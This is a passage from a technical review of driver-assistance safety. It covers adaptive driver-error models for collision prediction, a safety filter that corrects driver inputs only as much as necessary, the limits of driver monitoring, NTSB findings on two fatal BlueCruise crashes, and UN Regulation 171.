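Here σ₀ is the error at close range, σ_max is the largest error allowed, and k sets how quickly the error grows. In the model, the error reaches σ_max at 150 meters. For a driver with a σ₀ of 0.5 meters and a σ_max of 3 meters, the typical error for a car 50 meters away would be about 1.1 meters.

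These values differ between drivers and can change within seconds, so the software estimates them from what the driver does:

1. It starts with 20 guesses, each a different combination of close-range error, maximum error, sensitivity to approaching objects and delay.
2. It simulates the last half second of driving with each guess and compares the result with the car's actual path.
3. It gives more weight to the guesses that match best, and shifts all of them slightly at random in case the driver's state is changing.
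4. It uses the weighted average to simulate the next 3 seconds and issues a warning if this simulation contains a collision.

Unlike Dong and colleagues' controller, this model re-estimates its own parameters as it runs.

Sun and colleagues tested 41 people aged 20 to 35 in a full-size driving simulator. Each person took back control of the car 32 times at 100 kilometers per hour when roadworks blocked the lane ahead. They had 4 to 10 seconds' notice, and before most of the takeovers they were watching a video, playing a phone game or reading. The paper's figures imply about 349 collisions in 1,312 takeovers, or more than one in four. The task was deliberately difficult and the drivers faced no risk of injury, but the results still show that several seconds' notice does not ensure a safe takeover.

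The researchers then tested the model on 200 of the takeovers that ended in a collision. The table shows the percentage of these collisions that each method predicted at least a given time in advance:

| Method | 0.5 seconds | 1 second | 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive driver model | 89.5 | 80.5 | 58.5 |
| Driver model without the limitations | 41.5 | 12.0 | 0 |
| All vehicles keep their speed and direction | 22.0 | 19.5 | 15.0 |

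Every test case ended in a collision, so the results don't measure false alarms. A system that always predicted a collision would score 100 percent in every column. Testing the model on the roughly 960 takeovers without a collision would show whether a car could act on its warnings without constantly interrupting competent drivers. The comparison also doesn't isolate the benefit of adapting, because the second method leaves out human limitations altogether. A model with fixed, average limitations would be a fairer baseline.

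Sun and colleagues also compared the estimates with eye-tracking data. When the estimates indicated that a driver was judging distances unusually badly, the driver's gaze was usually abnormal at some point during the same period. The median match rate was 100 percent, and the mean was above 75 percent. Gaze counted as abnormal if its spread was in the lowest 10 percent or highest 25 percent of readings, or if fixations were unsteady, and any overlap counted as a match. With such broad criteria, many matches could have happened by chance, and the study includes no estimate of how many.

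Even a correct warning would mostly help the car's software. In one takeover the paper describes, the driver changed lanes to avoid the roadworks and collided with a car coming from behind. The model predicted the collision 2.6 seconds ahead. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react would have almost no time left to act, but the car would have enough time to adjust its speed or resist the lane change.

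### Correcting the driver as little as possible

If software does intervene, it has to decide how much of the driver's intention to keep. In *Safety with Agency*, Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025) developed a safety filter that changes the driver's steering, throttle and brake inputs only as much as necessary. They tested it in a racing simulator, where a failure meant leaving the track or hitting another car.

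The filter relies on two learned quantities. V(x) is the smallest safety margin the car will have from its present state x onward if it is driven as well as possible. The margin at each moment is the distance to the track edge or the nearest opponent, whichever is smaller. Q(x, u) is the same quantity if the car first takes action u. In Signal Temporal Logic, V is the highest robustness degree the car can still achieve for "the margin is always above zero". V differs from Dong and colleagues' lower bound, which is the worst case over a range of forecasts.

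A conventional last-resort filter does nothing until V reaches zero, then takes complete control. The human-centered filter acts earlier and more gently. It chooses the action u that

minimizes ‖u_driver − u‖² subject to Q(x, u) ≥ γV(x)

where γ is a number from zero up to, but not including, one. Suppose γ is 0.9 and V is 4 meters. The filter then allows any action that keeps the achievable margin at 3.6 meters or more. If the driver's own input would reduce it to 2 meters, the filter looks for the most similar input that meets the limit. When V is only 0.5 meters, the permitted loss is just 0.05 meters, so the filter becomes stricter as danger approaches.

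If V and Q were exact, the car would never leave the set of states from which it can stay safe. But neural networks estimate both, so the method has no safety guarantee, and Oh and colleagues rely on test results instead. Training took more than three weeks.

Eighty-three people took part. Each drove for five minutes without help, then for ten minutes with either the human-centered filter, the last-resort filter or no filter, and then for another five minutes without help. None of them knew which version they had. Drivers with the human-centered filter had almost no failures and left the track significantly less often than unassisted drivers. Collisions were also less common, but this difference was not statistically significant. The two filters did not differ significantly in safety.

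The human-centered filter intervened 30.3 percent of the time, compared with 19.7 percent for the last-resort filter, but its average change to the driver's input was smaller (0.184 against 0.305 on the study's scale). If these averages cover only the time when the filters were intervening, the two filters made nearly the same total correction. Drivers using the human-centered filter reported significantly more control and a smoother drive than those using the last-resort filter, and they were more satisfied than either of the other groups. Drivers may therefore mind frequent small corrections less than occasional large ones.

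Oh and colleagues conclude that their filter doesn't reduce drivers' sense of control compared with having no filter, but the evidence for this is weaker. Unassisted drivers rated their sense of control highest on average. The difference was not statistically significant, but with 25 to 29 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate reduction.

In this system, the person drives and the software supervises, the reverse of Level 2 automation. Keeping the person at the controls may help them stay attentive, and the filter does not have to hand over control in an emergency. It also avoids an all-or-nothing choice between the person's input and the software's, such as when a patient overrides an insulin pump. But the driver has to do all the driving, which many buyers of Level 2 systems want to avoid. Oh and colleagues also warn that long-term users may come to rely on the filter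 and fail to develop their own skills.

### Whether driver monitoring can restore attention

The main objection to Level 2 automation is that drivers come to rely on it. *Human Centered Non Intrusive Driver State Modeling Using Personalized Physiological Signals* (2026) describes an "irony of automation" in which the more reliable a system is, the harder it is for the person supervising it to pay attention. A driver who has watched a car steer correctly for a thousand kilometers has little reason to expect a mistake in the next one. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) cites two older experiments that support this. In one, drivers using automation responded to critical events much later than people driving manually, even with an audible warning to take over. In the other, drivers looked at the center of the road less and became more tired as the level of automation increased.

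*New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, from the campaign group European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), cites a 2006 study of everyday driving which found that looking away from the road for more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. At 100 kilometers per hour, a car travels 56 meters in two seconds. The study covered normal driving, so the risk with assisted steering could be lower when the car steers correctly and higher when it does not.

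Supporters of driver monitoring reply that the car can detect such lapses and correct them. A camera tracks the driver's head and eyes, and the system warns the driver when they look away for too long. A draft test procedure from Euro NCAP (2024), the European car safety rating program, distinguishes two ways of looking away. In an "owl" movement, the driver mainly turns the head, while in a "lizard" movement, the head stays still and mainly the eyes move, for example toward a phone held low. A camera that tracks only the head would miss lizard movements. The draft also describes a "high sensitivity mode", in which safety systems warn or intervene earlier because of the driver's state. This could partly make up for a slow reaction even if the warning doesn't restore attention.

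Whether the warnings restore attention is less certain. A rule such as "the driver never looks away for more than two seconds" is easy to write in Signal Temporal Logic:

G((eyes off the road) ⇒ F[0,2] (eyes on the road))

A driver who stares ahead while thinking about work satisfies this formula. Railways have had a similar problem with devices that require train drivers to press a pedal or button regularly. According to *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026), early studies found that drivers could learn to respond automatically, so they operated the device correctly even when they were less alert and less aware of their surroundings.

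Sun and colleagues likewise point to earlier evidence that hands on the wheel and eyes on the road are only weakly related to a safe takeover. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) illustrates one reason with an example in which a car, shortly before roadworks, asks a driver who is watching a film to check the road. The driver looks up briefly and claims to be ready. Looking up may show that the driver understands the situation, or only that the driver did what the car asked. The reply could express confidence in the car rather than readiness to drive.

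The request also changes the behavior the system measures. A driver who notices a blocked lane unprompted has shown more awareness than one who looks at it because the car prompted them, although the camera records the same gaze. A model trained on unprompted glances may therefore overestimate how ready a prompted driver is. An insulin monitor has a similar problem when its controller starts acting on the monitor's warnings. Feng mainly discusses Level 3, where drivers may watch films, but Level 2 systems also prompt drivers to look at the road.

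Feng cites a test-track study in which conversation with the car affected how sleepy drivers felt and how engaged they appeared, but the analysis did not establish whether they took over control better. Evidence on takeovers is needed most here. A convincing trial would randomly assign drivers to use the same Level 2 system with or without attention warnings, then compare how they respond to a rare failure after weeks of uneventful driving. Short simulator studies are unlikely to answer the question, because participants expect something to happen.

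People also differ in how they look and behave when tired or distracted. The 2026 work on physiological signals criticizes existing monitors for often applying the same model to everyone. Fitting the model to each driver could help, much as individual thresholds improved Zhou and colleagues' insulin monitor. This would require data from each driver both while alert and while inattentive.

### Two fatal crashes with hands-free driving

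Accident investigations show how these weaknesses can combine. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined two crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (March 2026) describes how, in each crash, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E hit stationary vehicles at highway speed.

The first crash happened in San Antonio on February 24, 2024, when a Mach-E hit a stopped Honda and killed the Honda's driver. The second happened eight days later in a work zone in Philadelphia, where another Mach-E hit two vehicles and killed their drivers. Collision Repair Mag, a trade publication, reports that investigators found no braking or steering by the driver or the car just before impact.

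The NTSB concluded that both drivers had relied too much on the automation. The Philadelphia driver was also intoxicated and using a phone, according to CNN (2026). In both cases, the car did not respond to the obstacle and the driver did not compensate. The driver monitoring systems missed glances away from the road and did not detect inattention well enough to help.

These crashes are a useful check on the simulations. In Chen and colleagues' tests, independent emergency braking prevented every forward collision caused by a wrong distance estimate, but neither Ford in the crashes braked for a stationary vehicle. The simulated driver always responded after 2.5 seconds, while the drivers in the two crashes did not respond.

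The NTSB recommended better detection of distracted drivers, stronger federal guidelines and performance standards, and changes to BlueCruise to reduce excessive speeding. It also called for cars to record crash data and report crashes automatically.

### What crash records cannot show

In an accompanying letter to the US transportation secretary, the NTSB (2026) points out that no federal rule requires these systems to record data. It also found that manufacturers did not always know about crashes that they had to report under a standing order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator. The number of reported crashes therefore depends partly on how well each manufacturer's cars record and transmit data, and a company that detects every crash may appear more dangerous than one that misses half of them.

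Sun and colleagues cite public reports of thousands of crashes involving Level 2 systems in recent years. Even a complete count would not show whether the systems make driving safer without the distance people drove with them on and a fair comparison with manual driving. For example, if one system has 100 crashes in 100 million kilometers and another has 50 in 10 million, the second has half as many crashes but five times the crash rate. Even these rates are not comparable if drivers use the first system mainly on motorways and the second mainly in cities.

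Crash rates for whole brands are even harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues cite studies in which Tesla had the highest rates of crashes and fatal accidents of any car brand in the United States. These rates include driving with the automation switched off and depend on who buys the cars and how they drive.

Investigations can explain a crash in much more detail, but they usually follow crashes serious enough to attract attention. They do not show how often a system prevented a crash, and they cannot establish what would have happened without the system. The intoxicated driver in Philadelphia might also have crashed in an ordinary car, or might have watched the road more carefully because nothing else was steering.

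### Rules for cars that share the driving

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets approval requirements for "driver control assistance systems", which correspond to Level 2. It entered into force on September 22, 2024, and includes general specifications, validation requirements and rules for monitoring the systems after approval. This monitoring could eventually provide some of the data that US investigators say they lack.

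GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) summarizes a March 2026 draft amendment to the regulation that would revise how the car detects that a driver has disengaged, what counts as visual engagement, and how the car responds when the driver is unavailable. It would also change the rules for withholding requests to put hands back on the wheel on highway-like roads. These requirements cover what the car can observe, so a system could meet all of them and still wrongly assess whether the driver is ready to act.

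In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed rules that let a car start a maneuver such as overtaking without the driver's explicit confirmation. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) reports that drivers could take their hands off the wheel on motorways but would have to keep them on it elsewhere, including in cities.

ETSC considers the change risky. Asking for confirmation at least gives the driver a reason to check the mirrors before the car starts to change lanes. Without it, a driver may not notice a bad decision until the car is already changing lanes, and a reaction time of 2.5 seconds could use up much of the time left to correct it.
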